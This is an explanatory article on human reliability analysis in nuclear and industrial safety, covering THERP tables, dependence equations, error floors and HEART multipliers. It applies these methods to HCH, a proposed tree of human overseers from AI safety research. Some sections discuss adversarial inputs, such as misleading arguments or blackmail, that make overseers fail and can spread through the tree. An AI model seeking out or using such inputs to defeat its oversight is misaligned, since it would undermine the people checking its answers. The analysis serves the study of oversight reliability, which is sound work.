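# Human error probabilities: what reliability analysis says about careful overseers, and what it cannot say about rare adversarial inputs

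## What a human error probability is and why a tree of overseers needs one

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people get tasks wrong. An analyst breaks a job, such as reopening a valve after maintenance, into steps, lists the ways a person could fail at each step, and gives each failure a probability, called the human error probability (HEP). The practice began in nuclear weapons work, became routine in nuclear power, and spread to oil production, air traffic control and other industries where an error can kill people.

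Human error probabilities also matter to HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a proposal from AI safety research. In HCH, a careful person answers a hard question with the help of copies of themselves, who can call on further copies, until there are perhaps a million small questions to answer. Each answer has some chance of being bad, and the smaller that chance is, the more we can trust the final answer. HCH is only a thought experiment, so nobody can count its errors. The closest thing to evidence is the data engineers have collected for about sixty years on the errors of assembly workers and reactor operators.

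### Errors over opportunities

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define the HEP as the probability that an error will occur when someone performs a given task. Where counts exist, it is a fraction:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

The hard part of calculating an HEP is deciding what counts as an error and what counts as an opportunity to make one. Suppose a clerk copies 200 ten-digit phone numbers from paper into a spreadsheet. She gets six digits wrong, spread over five of the numbers, then notices and fixes two of those numbers. If the task is typing a digit, her HEP is 6/2,000, or 0.003. If the task is copying a phone number, it is 5/200, or 0.025. If only the mistakes left in the saved file count, it is 3/200, or 0.015. If the task is producing a list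 with no mistakes, it is 1/1, because she had one opportunity and failed. And if the office uses only the area codes, to sort customers by region, a wrong last digit doesn't count as an error.

Swain and Guttmann build that last point into their definition of an error, which is an action outside the limits that the system sets. The definition implies no blame, and tighter limits produce more errors from the same behaviour. They also separate an error from its consequences. If an operator knocks over a cup of coffee and it lands on the floor instead of the control panel, the operator has still made an error, even though it did no damage. An HEP that counts errors caught in time, called "recovered" errors, is a different quantity from one that leaves them out, so two tables can give values that differ by a large factor and both be correct.

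At Swain's 1962 symposium *Human Error Quantification*, the psychologist James Altman described an attempt to score military electronics by how reliably people could operate them. Field studies suggested that a mission had about a 0.13 chance of containing at least one human error. The relevant missions averaged 50 steps per operator, so Altman divided and got 0.0026 per step. Laboratory studies of similar steps averaged 0.319, more than a hundred times higher. Altman thought the experimenters had apparently designed their tasks to produce plenty of errors, because two displays are easier to compare when people often misread both. His group scaled every laboratory figure down to match the field. That was defensible, but it meant that the absolute level of each number came from one rough field average, and the laboratory data supplied only the differences between tasks.

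Good counts of human error remain scarce. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes the ideal, in which the same people repeat the same task thousands of times under identical conditions and someone records every failure of a given type. Published data usually fall short of this, often because nobody reported how many times people did the task. Where both failures and attempts were counted, the rates vary so much between tasks that no single figure for "human error" would describe them all. For example, the paper cites maintenance work at nuclear plants with error rates of 1 in 7 for moving fuel assemblies with a handling machine and 1 in 888 for reassembling component elements.

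### From weapons assembly to reactor risk

Sandia Corporation, a prime contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, needed human error rates early because it worked on weapons that had to be highly reliable and that nobody would test in the field. Rook (1962), in *Reduction of Human Error in Industrial Production*, examined about 23,000 defects from nuclear weapon production and attributed 82 percent of them directly to human error. That November, Rook's colleague Alan Swain presented an early version of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, at the symposium where Altman spoke. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, calls THERP the first formal method of human reliability analysis and traces its later history. Swain and colleagues spent the 1960s collecting error rates, mostly for weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain discussed reactors with the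 Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, and by 1975 THERP was part of the Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of accident risks at commercial nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann did the human reliability work for that study and then wrote the handbook, which reached its final form in 1983, four years after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Risk assessors use HEPs in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates a plant's accident risk from the failure probabilities of its parts. They draw the possible course of an accident as a branching diagram in which each branch point is a success or a failure. Engineering data supply the probability that a pump fails, while an HEP is the probability that an operator fails to notice an alarm and start the pump. The assessors then combine the probabilities along each path to see which paths contribute most to the risk. According to Xing, Chang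 and DeJesus Segarra, who developed one of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer methods, the commission's staff rely on such assessments when they review changes to a plant's licence or judge how serious an inspection finding is.

A rough number is often enough for that purpose. Swain and Guttmann say that approximations are adequate for most human reliability estimates, and their sample entry gives a best estimate of 0.01 with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02, a tenfold range. They based many of the handbook's values on extrapolation or their own judgement (discussed in the section on THERP's tables). In *Research Information Letter No. 140* (1984), Minogue recommended the finished handbook to reactor regulators but urged caution, in case readers came to believe that precise estimates of these probabilities were possible.

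### One person, many copies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, devised HCH to say what it would mean for a machine to do what a person wants on problems too big for that person. In HCH, a person starts with a question, such as whether a town should repair its old bridge or replace it. She can split off smaller questions, such as what the repair would cost and how long the repaired bridge would last, and give each to an exact copy of herself. Each copy can do the same with her own question. Each copy returns her answer to whoever asked, and the first person uses the answers she receives to write her own.

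*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explanation of Christiano's approach, describes one version of the person at the desk, a human who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each input and whose main qualification is trying to be helpful. In practice, her helpers would be machine-learning systems trained to give the answers that she and her helpers would have given. HCH is the idealised version, useful for asking how good the result could be at best. Whether people can split hard problems this way is a separate, open question. The explanation's example is whether a crowd of people who don't know the material, with fifteen minutes each, could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook.

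An *overseer* is the person, or the human process, that answers or judges at one node of the tree. A *consultation* is one question put to one overseer, together with the answer. The *per-consultation failure rate*, written ε, is the probability that a consultation returns an unacceptable answer, averaged over the questions asked. So ε is what HRA calls a human error probability, for the task "answer this question", and it has the same difficulties as the clerk's phone list. Someone has to decide which answers are unacceptable, and whether a mistake the overseer catches before replying counts.

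### The arithmetic of a large tree

If one consultation fails with probability ε, it succeeds with probability 1 − ε. If N consultations succeed or fail independently, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Altman's group used the same rule in 1962 when it multiplied the reliabilities of single steps to score a whole mission.

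If every overseer above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below the root, it has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes, each requiring one consultation. At fifteen minutes per consultation, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 139 years to complete them.

| ε | Expected number of failed consultations | Chance of at least one failure |
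|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,111 | practically 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 0.99998 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

For comparison, Boring puts the usual starting values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which is at the top of the table or above it. The later section on a careful consultation covers whether those values suit an overseer. A tenfold uncertainty is tolerable in a reactor study but awkward here. In the table, lowering the error probability from one in a million to one in ten million takes the tree from probably containing a failure to probably containing none.

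Amplification combines many calls to a weaker decision-maker into one stronger decision. In a 2016 post, Christiano considered combining ten decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, where a single bad one ruins the result. The result is then bad about 10 percent of the time. Each further round of amplification multiplies the failure probability again, so it can approach 1 even from a tiny starting value. With ten decisions per round and a starting rate of one in a billion, the chance of failure is 63 percent after nine rounds and above 99.9 percent after ten.

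### When one failure ruins the answer

That calculation assumes that one bad decision ruins everything built on it. Without that assumption, the probability of at least one failure somewhere in the tree is a poor guide to whether the answer at the root is wrong. A copy six levels down may get the price of gravel wrong without changing the verdict on the bridge. An overseer who receives ten subanswers may notice that one contradicts the other nine. Similarly, Swain and Guttmann report that most human errors in the Reactor Safety Study would not have materially reduced the availability of the plant's safety systems.

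Suppose a bad subanswer spoils the answer of the overseer who receives it with probability q, independently of the others, and ε is 1 in 1,000. If q is 0.1, errors die out about as fast as the branching multiplies them, and the root answer is bad about 0.7 percent of the time. If q is 0.5, the root answer is bad more than 99 percent of the time. With ten subquestions per node, the threshold is near q = 0.1, because above it inherited errors become more common at each level up the tree. So the fraction of bad subanswers that overseers catch or can safely ignore matters as much as ε does, and in a deep tree it can matter more.

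The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one person. In HRA, *dependence* is the degree to which one failure makes a following failure more likely. Swain and Guttmann illustrate it with a technician who calibrates two gauges and has a 0.05 chance of error on each. With no dependence, the technician gets both wrong with probability 0.0025. If an error on the first gauge raises the chance of an error on the second to 0.20, the probability of two errors is 0.01, four times as high. Such dependence makes failures cluster, so for a given ε the formula overstates the chance that a tree contains any failure. But dependence also weakens every check, since a copy who reviews an answer is liable to make the same mistake as the copy who wrote it.

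Christiano's proposed remedy, *reliability amplification*, relies on this kind of check. Fault-tolerant computers run a calculation three times and take the majority result. If each run fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability that two or more fail is about 0.0003. In Christiano's scheme, three agents discuss a question, propose answers and vote. This is harder than comparing three sums, because an open question can have many good answers, and agents who have found different ones must recognise each other's as good. In Christiano's limiting case, agents choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers cannot agree with one another, no vote can push the failure rate below 1 percent. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, or one clever bad agent may persuade the other two.

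### Errors that depend on the question

Voting helps against *ordinary errors*, such as the clerk's wrong digits. These are slips, lapses and misjudgements that do not depend on one special input. An *input-triggered failure* is one that a particular input causes with high probability, however careful the person is. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives a misleading philosophical argument and a form of blackmail as possible examples, and adds that a corrupted overseer could pass the trigger on to others. If a question makes a person fail 90 percent of the time, a majority vote among three independent copies of that person fails about 97 percent of the time, so voting makes failure more likely.

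An input that triggers such a failure is an *adversarial input*, whether someone searched for it or an overseer came across it by chance. Christiano treats defending against them as a separate problem, security amplification, which a later section covers. HRA was not developed to solve this problem. Swain and Guttmann's handbook excludes malevolent behaviour, and its figures describe people who intend to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

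Averaging can hide these inputs. Suppose one question in a million makes an overseer fail every time. If questions arrive at random, this adds one in a million to ε, and a study of ten thousand consultations would almost certainly not include the question. But if an opponent knows the question and can ask it, the overseer's chance of failure is 1.

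## THERP: error rates from a handbook of task steps

Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to count how often operators mishandle them, so a THERP analyst divides a job into steps that resemble everyday tasks, such as reading a meter. The analyst looks up an error probability for each step in a handbook and combines these into a probability for the whole job. The analyst also has to decide how much one failure raises the chance of the next. For a job with several checks in a row, that decision can affect the result far more than the handbook's numbers.

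### Drawing the job as a tree

Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, use a small example. Operators have to restore signal power, restore control power, close a valve and start a pump. If they fail to close the first valve, a second valve will do. If they fail to start the pump, their supervisor can still start it. Before drawing anything, the analysts visit the plant, watch operators in a simulator, and ask them to walk and talk through the job. Then they draw each step as a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right. Any route from the top of the tree that ends in failure is a failure path, and this job has five:

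- The operators fail to restore signal power.
- They restore signal power but not control power.
- They restore both but close neither valve.
- They close the first valve, but neither they nor the supervisor start the pump.
- They miss the first valve and close the second, but nobody starts the pump.

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the five results. The rest of the method supplies the probabilities.

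### Looking up the steps

The handbook has 27 tables, and the analyst looks for the entry closest to each step. An entry has a nominal HEP, which is the starting value before any adjustment for circumstances, and an *error factor*, which expresses how uncertain that value is. These entries come from the final edition of 1983:

| Error | Nominal HEP | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | 3 |
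| Misreading an analogue meter | 0.003 | 3 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 | 3 |
| Omitting a step from a short written list with tick boxes | 0.001 | 3 |
| Omitting a step from a long written list without tick boxes | 0.01 | 3 |
| Omitting a step when the worker should use the written procedure but doesn't | 0.05 | 5 |
| Missing another person's error in a routine check, using written materials | 0.1 | 5 |
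| Missing another person's error in a routine check, without written materials | 0.2 | 5 |

Multiplying the nominal HEP by the error factor gives its upper bound, and dividing by it gives the lower bound. About 90 percent of real situations should fall between these bounds, which are 0.001 and 0.009 for an analogue meter. The nominal HEP is the median of a skewed (lognormal) distribution, so the mean is higher. It is 1.25 times the median with an error factor of 3, and 2.7 times with an error factor of 10. The per-consultation failure rate ε is a mean, so a THERP value should be converted from median to mean before it is used for ε.

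In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the handbook, Bell and Swain (1983) warn that counts of human error were scarce. Most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The error bounds are also based on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. Swain and Guttmann list their sources as nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, military and industrial records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. Bell and Swain advise analysts to use better data if they find it.

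The values also assume that the plant is running normally, that the workers are qualified and have been in their jobs for at least six months, and that the light and noise levels are adequate. A careful overseer in a quiet room would meet most of these conditions, but an overseer's work is mostly interpreting and deciding, while most of the table values are for people following rules. Bell and Swain had relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making.

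Boring and Gertman show how an error rate can mislead when it is applied to the wrong task. In THERP, a routine repetitive operation has an error probability between 0.003 and 0.01. At those rates, a concert pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance of the first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. Soloists do much better, presumably because they have practised the same sequence for months, which an overseer who gets a new question every time cannot do.

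### Adjusting for stress and experience

The analyst next multiplies the nominal HEP by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to account for stress, type of task and experience. The result is the *basic HEP*. When workers follow written steps under a heavy workload, the factor is 2 for skilled workers and 4 for novices. If they feel personally threatened, the factors are 5 and 10. A nominal HEP of 0.003 for a skilled worker becomes 0.006 under a heavy workload and 0.015 under threat. For diagnosing a problem under threat, the handbook uses a fixed failure probability of 0.25 for skilled workers instead of a multiplier.

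### Adjusting for dependence

A basic HEP describes a step on its own. For a step that follows a failure, THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the same form:

P(next step fails, given that the last one failed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the basic HEP of the next step, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is a weighted average of k (the error probability with no dependence) and 1 (certain failure). The table below applies the equations to a basic HEP of 0.003. Its last column gives the probability that three reviewers in a row all miss the same error, if each has this basic HEP and the second and third each depend on the reviewer before them.

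| Dependence | Weight a | Equation | Result for k = 0.003 | All three reviewers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.003 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.053 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.145 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 0.50 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

A triple failure is about 2,350 times as likely under moderate dependence as under independence. Suppose three copies of an overseer work on each of the 1,111,111 consultations in the tree described earlier, and a consultation fails only if all three err. Independent copies would produce 0.03 failed consultations on average, and moderately dependent copies about 70.

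More careful reviewers wouldn't help much, because when k is small, nearly all of the conditional probability comes from the weight a. If the second reviewer's basic HEP falls from 0.003 to 0.0003, their chance of missing an error that the first reviewer missed falls only from 0.145 to 0.143. Reducing it much further would require reviewers who are less alike, or a second reviewer who sees something the first did not.

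A basic HEP of 0.003 is also optimistic for a reviewer. The handbook gives 0.1 for a routine check. At that rate, three independent reviewers all miss an error with probability 0.001, and three moderately dependent ones with probability 0.005. Dependence raises the probability by a factor of five in this case, because the individual reviewers are not very reliable.

### Choosing a level

The analyst chooses the level. SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, uses the same five levels. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) advise checking whether the same person or crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether any new cue arrives between them. They attribute dependence between larger tasks to mindset. Operators who have misunderstood the situation take several wrong actions consistent with that misunderstanding,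 until some information corrects it.

SPAR-H also has a rule for tasks that several people check in turn. Dependence is at least moderate for the second checker and at least high for the third. If the first of the three reviewers is treated as independent of the author, the rule gives a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ that all three miss the error. Whaley and colleagues limit the rule to checkers who look over the worker's shoulder and whose relationship with the worker matters, for example because they trust each other and don't use a form.

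The right dependence level for copies of one person isn't obvious. A copy who reads an answer an hour later, alone and with a checklist, falls outside the SPAR-H rule. But that copy is still liable to share the author's misunderstandings. Low dependence therefore seems hard to defend for misunderstandings, though it might be fair for typing mistakes.

One failure can also make the next less likely. Boring and Gertman give the example of a failure that sets off an audible signal, after which the operator takes more care with the next step. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that THERP's equations leave out this negative dependence. They also argue that the equations can conflict with the laws of probability. Suppose event A happens 70 percent of the time and event B happens 4 percent of the time. Even if B happens only with A, it can follow at most 0.04/0.7,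 or 5.7 percent, of the occurrences of A, so "complete dependence", in which B always follows A, is impossible.

This is correct if k is the overall failure rate of the second step. But Yang and Park define k as the rate the step would have without any dependence. Dependence then raises the overall rate, and the contradiction disappears. Failure rates from field records already include failures that an earlier failure helped to cause, so an analyst who uses one as k counts some of the dependence twice.

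### Crediting recovery and adding up

In THERP, a *recovery factor* is anything that can prevent an error from doing harm, such as an alarm or a second person's check. The analyst multiplies the probability of the error by the probability that recovery fails. If a worker omits a step with probability 0.003 and a checker misses the omission with probability 0.1, the error survives with probability 0.0003. The handbook has a less generous value, 0.5, for a second checker on a routine task, and gives no credit for any checkers after that. (How well double checks work in practice is a matter for a later section.)

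The pump job can now serve as a worked example. Suppose every step has a basic HEP of 0.003, and the two backups, the second valve and the supervisor, each have moderate dependence on the failure that makes them necessary. Each backup then fails with probability 0.145, and the five failure paths come to:

| Failure path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Signal power not restored | 0.00300 |
| Control power not restored | 0.00299 |
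| Neither valve closed | 0.00043 |
| First valve closed, pump not started | 0.00043 |
| Second valve closed, pump not started | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.0069 |

Without backups the total would be 0.012, so the backups remove a little less than half of the risk. Making them fully independent would lower the total only from 0.0069 to 0.0060, because the two power steps have no backup and account for 87 percent of the current total. Analysts finish by changing uncertain values one at a time to see which affect the total. The level of dependence has little effect in this job, although it mattered most for the three reviewers.

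THERP takes a lot of work, and in the mid-1980s Swain wrote a shorter version called ASEP. It uses a basic HEP of 0.03 and gives every recovery a 0.1 chance of failing. Boring and Gertman say this shortcut makes the estimates somewhat pessimistic.

### Where the dependence weights came from

According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts kept using them unchanged for more than forty years.

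Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments. In each trial, a student operator used a simplified reactor simulator to raise power from 2 to 50 percent. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on so simple a simulator. For a pair of actions, suppose that w participants failed the first action and m of those also failed the second. Rearranging the general equation gives the weight:

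a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

The eight example pairs gave weights of about 20, 25, 33, 50, 53, 53, 100 and 100 percent. All eight are above THERP's moderate level of 14 percent, and five are roughly at or above its high level of 50 percent. If that held generally, analysts who assume moderate dependence would be too optimistic.

However, each pair had 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. One of the 100 percent estimates comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. The 20 percent estimate comes from five students who failed the first action, one of whom also failed the second. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for one in five runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent, which includes THERP's low, moderate and high levels. The examples also can't represent typical pairs, since all eight had at least one joint failure and a pair with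 none would have given a weight of zero.

The formula also needs a value for k, the chance that a student fails the second action when nothing has gone wrong before. Yang and Park couldn't estimate k from their data, because earlier actions might have influenced every later one, so they assumed 0.001, SPAR-H's value for a simple action. This looks far too low for these students, who failed the first action of a pair in 6 to 33 percent of trials. In one pair, students who failed the first action failed the second 53 percent of the time, which gives a weight of 53 percent if k is 0.001. But about a third of all students failed that second action, and if k were also a third, the weight would be about 30 percent. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore be due to inexperience.

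Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data. They also looked for features of a pair that predict dependence, and found higher weights for pairs within the same area of the display and for pairs that needed different kinds of thinking. They suggest the second result may arise because a diagnosis and the action that follows from it are one continuous task. For an overseer, that would mean a misread question carries over into the answer.

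### How low can a human error probability go?

Multiplying small probabilities soon gives results that are hard to believe. Three independent reviewers, each with a basic HEP of 0.003, would together miss only one error in 37 million. Analysts therefore often set a floor on human error probabilities.

Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single HEP in SPAR-H should be below 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, because smaller values ignore other unlikely events that could stop the operator from acting correctly. Heart attacks, for example, kill men in their forties at a rate of about one in a million per hour. An analyst who has calculated an HEP of 0.01 can ignore this risk. But if the calculated HEP is one in a million, the operator is about as likely to die at the controls as to make the error, and the calculation has left out heart attacks and many other unlikely events. Extra time doesn't rule out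 error, since a mistake can stop people from looking any further. The operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes. In their view, the evidence supports HEPs around one in a million only for highly repetitive and highly skilled actions, such as taking weapons apart.

A heart attack would matter less in HCH, because an overseer who collapses returns no answer, and whoever asked would notice. But the same reasoning applies to unlikely events that produce a plausible wrong answer, which would do harm. If 10⁻⁵ is a realistic lower limit for one consultation, the failure rate is at least a hundred times the ε of about 10⁻⁷ at which the tree described earlier would probably contain no failures.

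Minimum joint probabilities for several errors have been more controversial. In *Good Practices for Implementing HRA* (2005), Kolaczkowski and colleagues suggested that the joint probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not be below about 10⁻⁵ unless the analyst could justify it. Later guidance sometimes relaxed this to 10⁻⁶. In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (2016), Presley, Parry and colleagues say that neither value has any particular technical basis, but that many people have read the suggestion as an absolute limit. Whaley and colleagues asked Kolaczkowski and colleagues about it, and concluded that the suggestion was mainly meant to make analysts think about dependence. A lower value is acceptable if there are good reasons to believe the failures are independent.

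Three sensible arguments support a strict floor. Risk models discard very improbable sequences to save computing time, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence can remove an important accident from the results. Reviewers may also have little confidence in the analysis of dependence, which varies a lot in quality. And no method includes everything that can impair a whole crew, such as a colleague's sudden illness or a poor safety culture.

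Presley and colleagues object that a strict floor distorts the results. Suppose two combinations of errors each get the floor value of 10⁻⁵ because a crew member might have a heart attack. The model adds them to get 2 × 10⁻⁵. But one heart attack would cause both combinations, so the correct total is 10⁻⁵. The overestimate grows with the number of combinations. The floor also gives the same probability to an accident that operators have two or three chances to stop and one that they have four or five chances to stop, which doesn't help in deciding what to train them for.

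They recommend using the floor as a test. The analyst runs the model without it, then with it. If the decision stays the same, the floor doesn't matter. If the decision changes, the analyst examines the sequences responsible and writes out how the accident would unfold, to judge whether a common cause could defeat every action. For the three reviewers, the floor would raise the independent estimate from 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. That is still only about a sixth of the estimate for moderate dependence, so a floor is a poor substitute for working out how dependent the reviewers are.

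### Looking for the common cause directly

Two newer methods replace the fixed weights with an explanation of why one failure would make the next more likely. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. The failure may leave the crew with less time, a wrong idea of what is happening, or too few people or tools. The analyst then recalculates the HEP of the next action under those conditions. A quicker screening step uses preset values, but in both cases the result includes an explanation of what raised the probability.

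The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) released the final version of its own method in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, say that older approaches can produce tens of thousands of combinations of failures to examine. EPRI's method instead has analysts group actions that serve the same purpose and look for a credible single cause that would make them all fail. Analysts then add that cause to the risk model as a separate event with its own probability, much as engineers do for a fault that disables several pumps at once.

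One example is a group of seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The chance that operators fail to recognise the need for an action ranges from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻² across the group. If the seven failures were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The analysts therefore look for common causes. They rule out a single faulty instrument or a single skipped step, because the plant has several alarms and several procedures that lead to the right diagnosis. The remaining possibility is that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. EPRI recommends a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for this when there is less than an hour to recover, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ when there is more time. An alternative for groups of similar actions is to use the lowest of the seven probabilities, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A fire at the H. B. Robinson plant is cited as a case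 in which a crew did neglect the cooling of the seals.

The same approach would suit a tree of copies better than a fixed weight would. An analyst would identify the misunderstandings that would lead all the copies to the same wrong answer and estimate how often those occur, rather than judge whether the copies are moderately or highly dependent.

EPRI also keeps a floor, but enters it as one event shared by nearly all the operators' actions after an accident begins. The model can therefore count it once, which avoids the double counting that Presley and colleagues describe. The important numbers still come from judgement. The developers started with a value of 10⁻⁵ from EPRI's 2010 guidance, raised it to 5 × 10⁻⁵ because it was so uncertain, and multiplied the result by ten for accidents that leave little time. Peer reviewers examined the method in April 2026 and found no fundamental flaws,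 but asked for better documentation of the technical basis for choosing the groups.

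## HEART, SPAR-H and aviation methods: a base rate multiplied by circumstances

THERP takes a lot of work because the analyst has to look up every small step. In 1985 Jerry Williams proposed a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst treats the task as a whole, matches it to the closest of nine broad types, and starts with that type's error rate. The analyst then multiplies the rate by a factor for each circumstance that makes errors more likely.

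Several later methods have the same structure, including SPAR-H in nuclear power and CARA in air traffic control. They are easy to use, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices, and little evidence supports the rule for combining circumstances.

### HEART's task types and conditions

Eight of the nine task types are below. The ninth is for tasks that fit none of the others.

| Type of task | Base HEP |
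|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task, done at speed, with no idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly routine task done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, quick task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
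| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well-designed task that someone does several times an hour | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system command with the help of an automated supervisor | 0.00002 |

The highest rate is 27,500 times the lowest, so the choice of task type can matter more than all the later steps in the calculation. For example, changing the state of a system has a base rate of 0.26 without procedures or supervision and 0.003 with procedures and some checking, a difference of almost ninetyfold.

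HEART also has 38 *error-producing conditions*, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with the situation has the largest, 17. A shortage of time has 11, a signal that is hard to pick out from noise has 10, and unclear performance standards have 5. At the other end, boredom has about 1.4. Conditions are often present only in part, so the analyst judges what proportion of each one applies, up to a maximum of 1. The formula is

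HEP = base × Π[(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

where Π means multiplying together the bracketed terms for all the conditions.

Suppose a control-room operator has to switch a cooling system to its backup supply, following a procedure with some checking. The base rate is 0.003. The operator is rather short of time and has practised this less than other tasks, so the analyst chooses proportions of 0.4 and 0.1:

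| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.4 | (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 | 5 |
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.1 | (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 | 2.6 |

The HEP is 0.003 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.039, or about 1 in 26. Giving the operator enough time would lower it to 0.0078, while more practice would lower it only to 0.015, so adding time is the better first fix.

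If the analyst had classed the job as a complex task, with a base rate of 0.16, the same two conditions would have given 2.08, which can't be a probability. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight specialists in methods of this kind. The one who discussed HEART was not troubled by values above 1, and said they generally mean that the situation has a serious problem that someone should deal with.

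### What the proportion measures

The proportion has at least two interpretations. Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition is present. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, treat it as the strength of the condition's effect, from 0.05 for a very weak effect to 1 for a full one.

If the proportion is a likelihood, HEART's formula is simply an average over occasions when the condition is present and occasions when it is absent. In the cooling example, the operator would be fully short of time on 40 percent of occasions and fully unfamiliar with the task on 10 percent. If these happen independently, there are four cases:

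| Situation | Share of occasions | HEP | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 54% | 0.003 | 0.0016 |
| Short of time only | 36% | 0.033 | 0.0119 |
| Unfamiliar only | 6% | 0.051 | 0.0031 |
| Both | 4% | 0.561 | 0.0224 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.039 |

The operator is more likely to fail than to succeed on 4 percent of the occasions, and these account for more than half of the average. If the proportion instead measures how strongly the condition applies, the operator has the same 0.039 chance of error every time. The two interpretations describe very different risks but give the same HEP, so a reader can't tell from it which one the analyst had in mind.

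### Why multiply?

Baweja and colleagues asked their interviewees why their methods multiply the effects of different conditions. Most said there was no strong mathematical reason. THERP had done it that way, and multiplying tends to give higher, more cautious estimates.

The alternative is to add the effects. In the cooling example, the shortage of time adds four times the base rate and unfamiliarity adds 1.6 times, so the HEP would be 0.003 × (1 + 4 + 1.6), or 0.020, instead of the 0.039 from multiplying. The gap widens as conditions get worse. With both conditions at full strength, adding gives 0.081 and multiplying gives 0.561.

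Experiments on combined stresses, such as heat with noise, mostly suggest that their effects add. The HEART interviewee knew of no consistent evidence that conditions do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, which seems to count against HEART's multiplicative formula. But the interviewee for NARA, a nuclear version of HEART, recalled data in which several factors together had more impact than their sum. Most of the experiments tested only one or two factors, and Baweja and colleagues conclude that combinations of three need systematic testing.

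### The evidence behind HEART's numbers

Williams had little data to work with in 1985. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked the multipliers against the literature. They assessed about 25,000 papers, looking for experiments with at least ten people per condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable counts of errors rather than only reaction times. That left 180 papers. For each condition, they estimated the worst case from how the results clustered, using their own judgement about outliers.

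Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if there was no new evidence against it. Conflict between short-term and long-term objectives kept its multiplier, for example, although nobody has studied it systematically. They raised the other six multipliers:

| Condition | Old | New |
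|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
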